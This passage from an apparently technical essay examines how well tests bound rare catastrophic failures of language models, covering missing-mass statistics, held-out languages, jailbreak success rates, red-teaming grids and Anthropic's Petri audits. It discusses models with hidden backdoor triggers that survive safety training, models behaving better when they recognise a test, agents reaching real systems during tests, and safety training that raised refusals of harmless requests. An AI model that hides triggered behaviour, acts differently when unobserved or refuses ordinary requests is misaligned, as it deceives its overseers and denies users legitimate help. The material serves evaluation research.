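Negative weights make sense when the sources contain the same ingredients in different amounts. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in one source are jailbreaks and 20% in another, that jailbreaks succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and that the model never fails otherwise. The two failure rates are $10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Ordinary mixtures of the two sources can't go above 20% jailbreaks, but weights of $-1$ and 2 describe a source with 30% jailbreaks and correctly give its failure rate as $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

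In an experiment with coloured digits, a classifier had to tell low digits from high ones. In the two training sets, 80% and 90% of the green digits were high, while in the test set only 10% were. No mixture of the training sets produces the test set, but weights of 8 and $-7$ do, since $8 \times 80\% - 7 \times 90\% = 10\%$. On the test set, group DRO scored 22.3%, and the version of risk extrapolation with bounded negative weights scored 66.1%.

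The advantage didn't carry over to a standard test suite in which the researchers chose settings using only the training data. On four of its datasets, including a version of the coloured digits, a related form of risk extrapolation was about as accurate as ordinary training.

The extrapolated catastrophe rate also may not describe any possible traffic, because a negative weight can give some prompts a negative probability. In the three-source example, this would happen to a prompt that occurs in ordinary chat but never in role-play.

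The second defect is that making the model worse can improve its score. If the failure rate in ordinary chat rose a hundredfold, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, the extrapolated rate would fall from $2.99 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$, because chat has a negative weight. The method rewards equal rates across sources. This can help a classifier ignore a misleading colour, but it does not justify accepting more catastrophic outputs.

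If every listed rate is zero, the extrapolated rate is zero for any $\lambda$, because the weights can only rescale what the sources contain, and none of the sources contains $x^*$. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that no method can generalize to arbitrary new domains, so choosing which distributions to allow always involves an assumption.

### Estimating the share of prompts from outside the list

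Of the bounds above, only those based on contamination and total variation cover a trigger with zero probability, and they require a value for $\varepsilon$ or $d$. Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species, which is called the missing mass. For a language model, one could sort a sample of deployment prompts into categories and ask how likely the next prompt is to fall into a new one.

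The usual answer is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{\text{number of categories seen exactly once}}{n}.$$

The estimate works because any prompt in the sample can be treated as a new one and compared with the rest. If its category appears exactly once in the sample, none of the other prompts belong to it. The share of such prompts therefore estimates how often a future prompt will come from an unseen category. If a million prompts include 20,000 categories that appear once, about 2% of future prompts should come from unseen categories.

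Kalai and Vempala combine earlier results into an error bound that holds for every distribution. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a million prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.005. So even if no category appeared only once, the general bound would allow 0.5% of future prompts to come from unseen categories, which is 5,000 times too large a share for a bound near $10^{-6}$. Reducing the margin to $10^{-6}$ would take about 26 trillion prompts, or roughly 28 years of traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day.

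A better estimator than Good–Turing can't reduce the worst-case error by much. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large sample sizes $n$, every method has a mean squared error of at least about $0.25/n$ on some distribution. For a million prompts, that is a typical error of 0.0005, and the Good–Turing estimate has a typical error of at most about 0.0008.

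The margin can be much smaller when few categories are rare. Rajaraman and colleagues find that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{M}(1-\widehat{M}) + 2T\big]}{n},$$

where $\widehat{M}$ is the estimate itself and $T$ is the number of categories seen exactly twice, divided by $n$. If a million prompts typically contain 100 categories seen once and 100 seen twice, the estimate is about $10^{-4}$ and the typical error about $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The formula leaves out a remainder that shrinks faster than $1/n$ but whose size the paper doesn't specify, so it isn't a guarantee for any particular sample.

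*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives explicit guarantees. Its upper margin depends on the expected number of categories that appear at least twice. If that number is 1,000 for a million prompts, the missing mass has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. This margin is about 45 times tighter than the general one, but the testers still have to estimate the average.

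Testers can also bound the missing mass using only the rule of three. They record every category in the first half of the sample, then check the second half for new ones. Once the first half is fixed, each later prompt has the same probability of being new, so the rule applies as it would to any other clean test. If 500,000 later prompts contain nothing new, the missing mass is below $6 \times 10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. Three million later prompts with nothing new would lower the limit to $10^{-6}$. Testers can therefore measure an $\varepsilon$ this small in principle, provided that new categories stop appearing.

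New categories may never stop appearing. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, a constant fraction of the items appear exactly once, however much data is collected. Suppose a million prompts fall into 100,000 categories, half of which appear once. The estimated missing mass is then 5%. A formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues for data of this kind predicts that a second million prompts would add about 41,000 new categories. The missing mass would shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it from 5% to $10^{-6}$ would take 2.5 billion times as many prompts.

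### Why a small missing mass may not mean a small outside share

The estimate also depends on how broad the categories are. If they are broad, such as "coding" and "homework", the sample soon covers them all and the missing mass is close to zero. If every distinct text is its own category, nearly every prompt is new and the missing mass is close to 1. Neither number is the $\varepsilon$ in the contamination bound. A homework question that contains a secret code belongs to a familiar category, but it may still have zero probability under every source the testers used. The missing mass could be used as $\varepsilon$ only if the prompts within each familiar category followed the same distribution in use as in testing.

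Srivastava considers measuring the trigger more directly, with a probe that reads the model's internal activations during deployment and flags prompts that seem to set off the trigger. The testers then correct the count of flagged prompts for the probe's known error rates. If the probe is right 90% of the time both on triggers and on other prompts, about 1.5 million samples each from testing and deployment are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 1%, with 95% confidence. To estimate it to within $10^{-6}$, the same formula gives about 150 trillion samples each. Fewer might be enough, but the method also requires someone to know which internal state to look for.

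All the missing-mass bounds assume that the prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unrealistic even for ordinary text, since each word in a sentence depends on the words before it. Messages from the same user are also related. If 50,000 users each send 20 messages about a hobby that nobody else in the sample mentions, every category appears 20 times and none appears once. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, although the next new user may well bring up another hobby. Counting each user once corrects this and raises the estimate to 100%, but it also cuts the sample from a million to 50,000, which widens the general margin to about 0.023.

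Counting users doesn't correct for drift, because the distribution changes over time. In Hilton's example, a model behaves differently once the year seems to be 2032. A sample from 2026 could contain billions of prompts with no sign of 2032, and the missing mass for 2026 could in fact be tiny. Six years later, a large share of prompts might contain the trigger. Testers can check whether new categories have appeared at a steady rate, but a steady past rate doesn't rule out a sudden change.

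An attacker can break the assumption on purpose by learning which sources the developer tested, looking for prompts that none of them would produce, and sharing any that work. The attacker's future prompts aren't random draws from past traffic, so a sample of that traffic can't bound how common they will become. At 2.5 billion messages a day, an outside share of $10^{-6}$ is 2,500 messages, which one person with a script could send.

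## What happens in contexts left off the list

No guarantee covers prompts that every listed source leaves out, because a model could in principle answer them in any way. But models learn behaviors that carry over to new situations, and a model that refuses a request in 44 languages may well refuse it in a 45th. Researchers can measure how much behavior carries over by leaving a context out of training and then testing the model on it.

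### Hotel reviews after restaurant reviews and news

Topic CVaR, the method that caps how much each topic's weight can grow, improved a language model's performance on text from outside its training data. Oren and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when predicting the next one, so lower is better. With ordinary training on Yelp reviews alone, the model had a perplexity of 32 on new Yelp reviews. This rose to 43 when 90% of the training text was news.

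The researchers kept 500,000 Yelp sentences in the training data and added more and more news, up to 4.5 million sentences. A little news helped, but once Yelp made up less than 40% of the text, ordinary training produced much worse results on reviews. At 10% Yelp, topic CVaR lowered the perplexity by 5.5 points, half the increase the added news had caused.

They then tested the models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which weren't in the training data. Topic CVaR beat ordinary training by about 4 points, nearly three quarters as much as it did on Yelp.

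Hotel and restaurant reviews have a lot in common, including frequent comments about service, but hotel reviews focus more on rooms and locations and restaurant reviews more on food. Topic CVaR did better than ordinary training on typical Yelp sentences about food and service, but worse on some sentences about locations and accidents. So its gain on hotel reviews probably came from the language they share with restaurant reviews, and it may have helped less with language specific to hotels.

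Training a model for more distributions doesn't always help it on a new one. Sentence CVaR, which trains for the worst case over every large enough set of sentences instead of over mixtures of topics, raised the perplexity on Yelp above 80.

Perplexity is also an average over all the test text. A gain of 4 points is good evidence about how the model performs on ordinary hotel reviews, but the gain would barely change if the model handled one sentence in a million disastrously.

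### Unfamiliar kinds of image

Image classification provides a larger test of group DRO. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models on the dataset's other domains and tested them on the one left out. They compared 14 training methods, including group DRO, and trained 58,000 models.

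No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. *Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective* (2024) gives accuracies on hidden domains for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 84.2% | 84.4% |
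| VLCS | Photograph collections | 77.3% | 76.7% |
| OfficeHome | Styles of picture | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| DomainNet | Styles of picture | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Average | | 64.2% | 60.7% |

DomainNet accounts for more than half of the gap, and without it group DRO is less than two points behind. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for ordinary training differ from those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who report 85.5% on PACS. By that figure, group DRO would be behind on PACS too.

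Group DRO also didn't help on the hardest hidden domain in VLCS, which may be a fairer test than the average for a method designed for the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 63.4% for group DRO on that domain and 64.3% for ordinary training, a difference within the margin of error. On the other three domains, group DRO scored 2.1 points higher, 3.9 points lower and 0.4 points lower than ordinary training.

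This makes sense if each domain is difficult for its own reasons. Group DRO puts the most weight on the training domain with the highest loss, but a new domain may be difficult for different reasons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that doing well on familiar data is a dominant factor in doing well on unfamiliar data. If so, a developer might protect an unlisted context better by improving the model in general than by concentrating on the worst listed source.

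A developer also has to choose settings, such as the learning rate, without seeing the unlisted context. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the hidden domain, ordinary training improved by 2.3 points, more than any method gained over ordinary training. They don't accept choosing settings this way as a valid basis for comparing methods. They argue that any rule for choosing settings assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

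Some of the success on hidden domains may come from pre-training, in which a model first learns from a very large general dataset. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) split DomainBed's images by how well pre-training had prepared the model for them. CLIPood, one of the best methods, got 84.7% right on the images the model was well prepared for and 57.1% on the others. Specialized methods beat ordinary training by up to 10% on the harder images, so the training method may matter more there than DomainBed's averages suggest.

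The same problem affects tests of chatbots. A context that developers left out of safety training may still be common in the text the model was trained on earlier. If so, good results in that context don't show how the model would behave in one that is entirely new to it.

### Languages left out of safety training

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran a similar test on language models. They took harmful English requests, replaced the dangerous words with blanks, translated the resulting templates, and filled the blanks with new words in each language. This produced many harmful requests in 44 languages, along with harmless requests built from the same templates. They trained several small open models to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. For three of these models, they compared results in the languages used for training with results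 in the languages left out.

They then tested the models on different requests in 60 languages, including 16 that the safety training had left out. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained languages, before | 10.2% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Trained languages, after | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Left-out languages, before | 11.0% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
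| Left-out languages, after | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Worst trained language, after | 1.7% (Finnish) | 23.1% (Amharic) | 4.3% (Estonian) |
| Worst left-out language, after | 9.7% (Zulu) | 7.5% (Nepali) | 6.4% (Zulu) |

On average, excluding English, training lowered the attack success rate in the left-out languages to within 1.2 points of the rate in the trained ones. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general habit of refusing rather than a separate rule for each language.

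The last two rows compare a worst-source figure with the rates for sources left off the list. A developer who reported the rate for Apertus's worst trained language would have given 1.7%, but the rate in Zulu, which was left out, was nearly six times as high. Hausa, also left out, had a rate of 6.9%. The other 14 left-out languages averaged 1.4%, so the list gave a good idea of the rate in a typical new language but not in the worst one.

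Being on the list seems to have made a real difference for languages with little training text. Yoruba was in the safety training, and its rate on Apertus fell from 26.7% to 1.2%. Zulu was not, and its rate started lower, at 12.4%, but fell only to 9.7%.

For Olmo, the worst listed rate was higher than the rate in every left-out language. Most of the margin comes from Amharic, where the rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training. Without Amharic, the worst listed rate would be 8.2%, in Hindi, just above the 7.5% in Nepali. The size of the rise in Amharic may be unreliable. Neuwinger and colleagues mention that another model often got stuck repeating itself in Amharic, which makes answers hard to score.

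Some of Olmo's improvement may also reflect a greater tendency to refuse requests of all kinds. After training, it refused 19.8% of the harmless requests, up from 2.7%. In Belarusian, one of the left-out languages, refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.8% to 36.1%. A general increase in refusals can't explain the results for Apertus, which refused fewer harmless requests after training than before.

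All of these rates are for answers in which the model always chose its most likely next word. Such a test can miss failures that appear when the model picks words at random, as Angell and colleagues found. A rate of 1% is ten thousand times a target of one in a million, so the study is evidence that common failures become less common in new languages, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

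### New wordings and new attacks

The training data included paraphrases of each template, so the study doesn't test whether safety training carries over to new wordings. But before doing any training of their own, Neuwinger and colleagues compared the direct translation of each template with two paraphrases on seven existing models, using requests from WildGuardMix and HarmBench.

| Model | WildGuardMix, direct | WildGuardMix, paraphrased | HarmBench, direct | HarmBench, paraphrased |
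|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Paraphrasing made the WildGuardMix requests more successful against all seven models, but not the HarmBench requests. Neuwinger and colleagues think this is because a HarmBench request is a single direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly repeats. A WildGuardMix request often wraps the question in a long story or set of instructions, and a paraphrase changes that framing.

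The words in the blanks mattered even more. Most harmful answers came from templates that got a harmful answer with some fillings but not others. On the WildGuardMix requests, 14.4% of templates got a harmful answer from Apertus-70B with their first filling, and 25.8% did with at least one of up to five fillings. A tester who tried each template once would have missed nearly half of the templates that could get a harmful answer.

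Results in English did not reliably predict results in other languages, and could underestimate or overestimate the risk. Olmo-3.1-32B refused all 200 of the original English HarmBench requests but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English originals and 5.3% of the translations. At least one translated version of every HarmBench request drew a harmful answer from each model, but each request had about 870 versions, so this result shows what a persistent attacker could find rather than the risk of a single attempt.

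It is harder to learn about new kinds of attack from this study. Jailbreaks wrapped around harmful requests succeeded against Apertus-8B 31.8% of the time before training and 0.2% after. But the training data also contained wrapped requests, so the models may have learned only to recognise that style. A proper test would leave a whole family of attacks out of training, such as those that spread a harmful request over several messages.

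The same design would work for personas. Developers could train a model to refuse harmful requests while playing 15 characters and test it on five others. The results for languages might not carry over, because translating a request leaves its meaning unchanged, whereas a persona can change what the model thinks it is supposed to do. For example, a model playing a villain might treat giving harmful advice as part of the role.

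### What a set of left-out contexts can support

Testing on left-out contexts allows a modest statistical claim. Suppose that somebody chooses contexts at random from a large population, and the model's failure rates in $m$ of them are known. If one more context comes from the same population, each of the $m+1$ is equally likely to have the highest rate. Ignoring ties, the probability that the new one is worse than all the others is

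$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With 16 left-out languages, this is about 6%. The formula doesn't limit how much worse the new language could be, so that language's failure rate could be 100%.

The claim also depends on the new context being a random draw from the same population. Languages might roughly meet this condition if the researchers picked the 16 without regard to how the models behave in them, but a context chosen by an attacker certainly doesn't.

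A trigger that a tester doesn't know about is even further from a random draw. Researchers have deliberately trained language models with hidden triggers, and found that the harmful behaviour can survive later safety training while the models behave well whenever the trigger is absent. Such a model could pass every test above, refusing harmful requests in Zulu, in new wordings and in unfamiliar personas, because none of those prompts contains the trigger. Testers can't write a test for a trigger they haven't thought of, whereas they can name a language that is missing from the training data and write prompts in it.

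### When the cue is the test itself

The most worrying cue may be evidence that nobody is testing the model. Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use, and some behave better when they appear to believe they are being tested.

If a model behaves well only on prompts it classifies as tests, real use becomes a context missing from the list, even when the test prompts cover the same subjects and languages as real ones. A model that receives only the prompt can respond differently to two identical prompts only by chance. So if it reliably recognises tests, the test prompts must differ from real ones in some way, perhaps by including an unusually tidy set of files or the name of a company that doesn't exist.

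The figures from Williams and colleagues for GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations but only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, show how large the difference can be. The total variation distance between these two kinds of transcript must be at least about

$$0.989 - 0.054 = 0.935.$$

Part of the difference may come from the replies rather than the prompts. But if the prompts alone were that far apart, the bound based on this distance would allow a failure rate of up to 93.5% in deployment, even if the model had no failures in testing.

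To see what recognition could do to a measured rate, imagine a model that never fails when it takes a conversation for a test and fails with probability $q$ when it takes it for real. If it sorts conversations as GPT-5.2 did, its failure rates are

$$\text{conventional test: } 0.011\,q, \qquad \text{real use: } 0.946\,q.$$

The rate in use is 86 times the tested rate. If the model recognised every test, the tested rate would be zero for any value of $q$, and adding more prompts or sources would not change that.

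Replaying real conversations does much better on this measure. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so the imaginary model would fail at a rate of $0.949\,q$ in the replay, almost exactly its rate in use. Replays may still be distinguishable from real traffic, because a different model might notice something that GPT-5.2 missed. A model that can label a transcript correctly when asked also may not use that knowledge when deciding how to act.

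### When a test is connected to the real world

Developers can also make the opposite mistake, believing a test is isolated when it is connected to real systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents being tested had reached other organisations' real systems.

The list may include an isolated test while the agent is actually working in a context where its actions affect the outside world. The prompt may be exactly the one the testers intended, but the model's output has different consequences. If the exercise is to attack an imitation company, the same attack on a real company would be a crime, but a catastrophe detector that assumes isolation would mark both as harmless.

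The agent, too, may mistake a real system for part of the exercise and do things it would refuse to do if it knew the system was real. Good behaviour in ordinary use is then weak evidence of how it will act in a test with a hidden route to real systems.

A longer list of prompt sources wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because testers could wrongly describe every new entry as isolated. They have to check the computers and networks themselves, because whether a system is connected doesn't depend on the prompts.

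### Separating poor generalization from a concealed trigger

A model may fail in an unlisted context because its safety training did not reach that context, as seems to have happened with prompts in Zulu, or because the context happened to contain a trigger for the failure. The developer needs to know which, because more varied training should help with the first problem but may leave the trigger in place.

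Researchers could separate the two by writing the same requests in several contexts, some listed and some not, and adding the suspected cue to a randomly chosen half of the requests. The numbers below are invented.

| | Cue absent | Cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalization, trained language | 1% | 1% |
| Poor generalization, left-out language | 10% | 10% |
| Concealed trigger, trained language | 1% | 60% |
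| Concealed trigger, left-out language | 1% | 60% |

Because prompts get the cue at random, a large difference between the columns must come from the cue. To check for test recognition, the researchers could add signs of an artificial test to a random half of a set of real conversations. If the model behaves better with those signs, it is probably responding to them.

A second check is to train on a related context. If the model fails in Zulu because safety training doesn't generalize to it, adding examples in Xhosa, a closely related language, should lower the failure rate in Zulu. It should have much less effect on failures caused by a trigger that is absent from the Xhosa examples.

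Both checks require somebody to suspect the right cue. To learn how often testers would find a cue they don't suspect, one team could plant a different trigger in each of 20 models and mix these with 20 clean models. A second team, not told which models are clean, would test all 40 on its usual list of sources and contexts and say which ones it thinks have triggers. Without the clean models, the second team could get a perfect score by saying that every model has a trigger.

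Even if the second team found all 20 triggers without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 14%. That limit would apply only to triggers like the planted ones, which people would have chosen. A model that developed its own trigger might rely on a cue that neither team would think of.

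## How sources, personas and contexts are chosen in practice

People can't list prompt sources they haven't thought of, so the estimated risk from the worst source depends heavily on how they make the list. They may borrow a taxonomy of harms, cluster existing text with an algorithm, or write scenarios by hand. Some methods avoid naming groups of prompts, and others keep adding to the list during testing.

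### Crossing two published taxonomies

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other. To stop the attacker from repeating a few tricks, it sorts attacks into a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles, and rewards attacks in cells that earlier attacks have rarely used. The risk categories come from Llama-Guard-4, a Meta safety classifier, and include violent crimes, privacy and elections. The styles come unchanged from an earlier red-teaming method and include slang, role play, misspellings and emotional manipulation.

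Yu and colleagues dropped two of Llama-Guard-4's 14 categories. They removed sexual content because the automated judge flagged harmless prompts in that category far more often than in the others, which would have made the category's scores mostly noise. They kept sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation in the grid. They removed code interpreter abuse because their defender handles only text and has no tools to abuse.

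Both decisions make sense for the experiment, but neither means that the excluded category is safe. The failure rate for sexual content is unknown without a working judge. Code interpreter abuse becomes relevant once a model is connected to a code interpreter, so a developer who borrowed the grid to test a coding agent would have a serious gap in coverage. Removing a source can also only lower the headline number or leave it unchanged, because that number is the maximum over all the sources tested.

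The remaining categories are broad. "Non-violent crimes" covers fraud, arson, drug offences and hacking, and "indiscriminate weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. A high failure rate on one narrow topic, such as nerve agents, may barely raise the category's overall rate. The same problem arises with rare combinations of features.

Each attack also gets exactly one category and one style, so the grid has no cell for role play written in slang. The attacker labels each attack with its intended cell, and a program reads the label. This avoids relying on another model to classify the attack, but an attacker could earn a reward by falsely labelling an attack with a rare cell. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by first training the attacker on correctly labelled examples, and they audit the labels afterwards.

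The DACE attacker used most of the grid, but unevenly. Over the last 15 training steps, it used 106 of the 120 cells, while the attacker from an earlier method, MAGIC, used 55. But the entropy of their attacks, which measures how evenly they were spread, was nearly the same, at 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC. Attacks spread equally over $m$ cells have an entropy of $\ln m$, so these figures correspond to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. Many of the 106 cells must have received very few attacks. The final store of successful attacks was more even, equivalent to about 74 equally used cells.

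Yu and colleagues also tested the defender on attacks that no cell describes, in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. The attacker tried ten strategies for each of 158 harmful tasks. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of the tasks before training and 79.1% after. The success rate of individual strategies fell from 50.7% to 37.5%. The DACE attacker's single-message attacks succeeded only 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against defenders from the same stage of training. Training helped somewhat against attacks outside the grid, but the low failure rates on attacks from the grid were a poor guide to the rate in longer conversations.

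### Clustering existing text

Clustering draws distinctions from the text, whereas a taxonomy contains the ones its makers thought important. Oren and colleagues found the topics for topic CVaR with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur together. LDA assigns each word in a sentence to a topic, and the researchers put the sentence in the topic with the highest total probability. They chose 10 topics because that number gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

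In the experiment, topic CVaR with these clusters came close to a version trained with the true source of each sentence (Yelp or news). But restaurant reviews and news articles differ in much of their vocabulary. Prompts that contain a trigger may be harder to cluster, because the trigger might be a single word in an otherwise ordinary prompt.

Cleaning the text can remove the trigger before clustering starts. Oren and colleagues replaced every named entity with a tag for its type, using a tag set that includes dates. A sentence about 2026 then looks the same as one about 2032, so no clustering algorithm could separate the prompts that set off Hilton's date trigger. They also replaced words outside a fixed vocabulary with a single placeholder. These steps are reasonable for measuring perplexity, but a developer who clusters prompts for a safety test should keep dates and strange strings.

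The reported maximum also depends on the number of clusters. Suppose a sample of 10 million prompts includes 100 with a trigger that always causes a failure, and the clustering puts all 100 in the same cluster. With 10 equal clusters, the worst one has a failure rate of 100 in a million, or $10^{-4}$. With 10,000 equal clusters, the worst one has a failure rate of 100 in a thousand, or 10%, which is a thousand times higher for the same model and prompts.

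As with combinations of persona, language and tool access, splitting a source can raise the true maximum but not lower it, and merging sources has the opposite effect. This gives a developer who wants a low risk estimate a reason to prefer broad groups, although very narrow ones do take a lot of work to measure.

### Writing scenarios by hand

Clustering finds only situations that users have already brought up, so developers also write scenarios themselves. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user, writes the system prompt and simulates any tools, while a judge model scores the conversation.

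Many seeds are personas. In one, the user believes that their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. In another, a hospital administrator gives the model access to a monitoring system that it could switch off. A third, much less realistic, has the auditor communicate only in up and down arrows.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how the company writes seeds. Its writers spend most of their time brainstorming behaviours and scenarios, including some that would matter only for more capable models. They draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then drop ideas that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to give an informative result, try the rest on a few models, and revise them after reading the transcripts.

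This process works better for common misbehaviour than for rare catastrophes. A scenario in which a model fails once in 10,000 attempts would look uninformative after a few trial runs. Anthropic sometimes tries drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, but newer models may have faults that older ones lack.

Anthropic found in 2025 that language models were good at turning one seed scenario into many similar ones, but not particularly strong at inventing scenarios from scratch. A list expanded by a model could therefore contain thousands of entries that all come from a few human ideas.

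| | Scenarios | Sessions per model | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, October 2025 | 111 | 555 | Average scores |
| Petri 2.0, January 2026 | 181 | 362 | Average scores |
| Anthropic's internal audit | About 1,150 | 2,300 | Scores on about 30 dimensions |

The figures for the internal audit come from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary. Another outside summary, *Petri*, gives 362 scenarios for Petri 2.0, but this is probably the number of sessions, since two auditors each ran all 181 seeds.

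A model's average score depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour in question. If a model gets the worst possible score of 1 on one seed and 0 on the others, its average is 0.0090 with 111 seeds. Adding 70 seeds on which it scores 0 lowers the average to 0.0055, a drop of 39% with no change in the model. Anthropic calls the share of relevant seeds "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 makes such a comparison, reporting better scores for Opus 5 than for Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on its automated audit.

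A comparison on the same list is reasonable, but it doesn't show how badly either model does in its worst scenario. The data couldn't show this for rare failures anyway. Petri 2.0 and the internal audit both run about two sessions per scenario. If both are clean, and one treats them as independent draws, the 95% upper limit on that scenario's failure rate is

$$1 - \sqrt{0.05} \approx 78\%.$$

Anthropic could report the highest observed score, but with so few sessions it would depend a lot on luck.

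The scenarios can also change while the list keeps its name. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote existing seeds to make them more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor to be redone. Together, these changes produced a median 47.3% reduction in signs that Claude models recognised the test. But several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. After reading transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious, so some models missed or ignored them. A reader who compared scores from the old and new lists might think that those models had become safer.

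Petri is now a joint project of the software group Meridian Labs and the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lets users run all of its more than 170 built-in seeds or only some of them, so two reports based on Petri could have tested different scenarios.

A gap in a shared list can also persist from one model to the next, because Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders may be best placed to find such gaps. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic wrote that designing these scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

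### Leaving the groups unnamed

Duchi and colleagues take the worst case over every slice of the data above a minimum size, so they don't need to list the groups in advance. If the minimum is 1% of the data, the worst slice might be Welsh role-play prompts, even if nobody had thought of grouping prompts that way.

The worst slice's failure rate can still understate the risk from a trigger rarer than the minimum slice size, because even a slice that includes every trigger prompt must be filled up with harmless ones. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger that always causes a failure, and the model never fails otherwise, the worst 1% slice has a failure rate of only $10^{-4}$. Someone who sent only trigger prompts would see a failure rate of 100%, 10,000 times higher. Lowering the minimum size to one in a million would remove this gap in theory, but the testers would need about 3 million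 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the trigger has zero probability in the data, no slice contains it.

Testers must also decide which features of each input to record. Duchi and colleagues assume that the risk for a given input is the same across groups. This is a good assumption for a language model if the recorded input includes everything the model sees. It can fail if testers record only the user's message, because the same message could be harmless under one system prompt and dangerous under another. Duchi and colleagues discuss a similar problem in predicting reoffending, where unrecorded differences in income or location can affect the outcome. They extend their method to allow for hidden factors, but the tightness of the resulting limit depends on how strongly those factors affect the risk.

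If the worst case over all slices seems too pessimistic, testers can allow only some features to shift, such as the user's location. This makes the result more realistic, but testers must choose the features in advance, much as they would choose the axes of a grid.

Prompts have so many features that the statistical guarantee is weak. When the testers have only one answer per input, the error in one version of the guarantee shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of features. With nine features, halving the error takes about a thousand ($2^{10}$) times as many examples. Duchi and colleagues found that the method did better than the guarantee in practice, and they suspect the guarantee is too pessimistic.

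### Labelling only some of the examples

Sometimes the groups are known but labelling every example would cost too much. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) studies training data in which about 10% of the examples have group labels. Its method considers every assignment of the rest that roughly matches the groups' estimated shares of the data, then trains against the one with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, this loss is at least as high as the true worst-group loss.

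The table gives accuracy on the smallest group for two of the image tasks described earlier.

| Training | Waterbirds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 45% |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44% | 40% |
| Worst compatible assignment | 65% | 49% |
| Group DRO, all examples labelled | 83% | 80% |

Using the unlabelled examples was clearly better than discarding them, but full labels helped much more. The estimated shares are also imprecise for small groups. In Waterbirds, only five of the 508 labelled images came from the smallest group. By the formula of Lokhande and colleagues, 508 labels are enough to estimate a group's share to within about six percentage points with 95% confidence, but this group's share is only about 1%.

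The method assumes that the number of groups is known and that labels are missing at random. Both assumptions are doubtful for dangerous prompts. The known groups don't include triggers that no one has noticed, and attackers won't label their traffic as jailbreaks, even if customers label theirs as "coding" or "customer service".

### Lists that grow during testing

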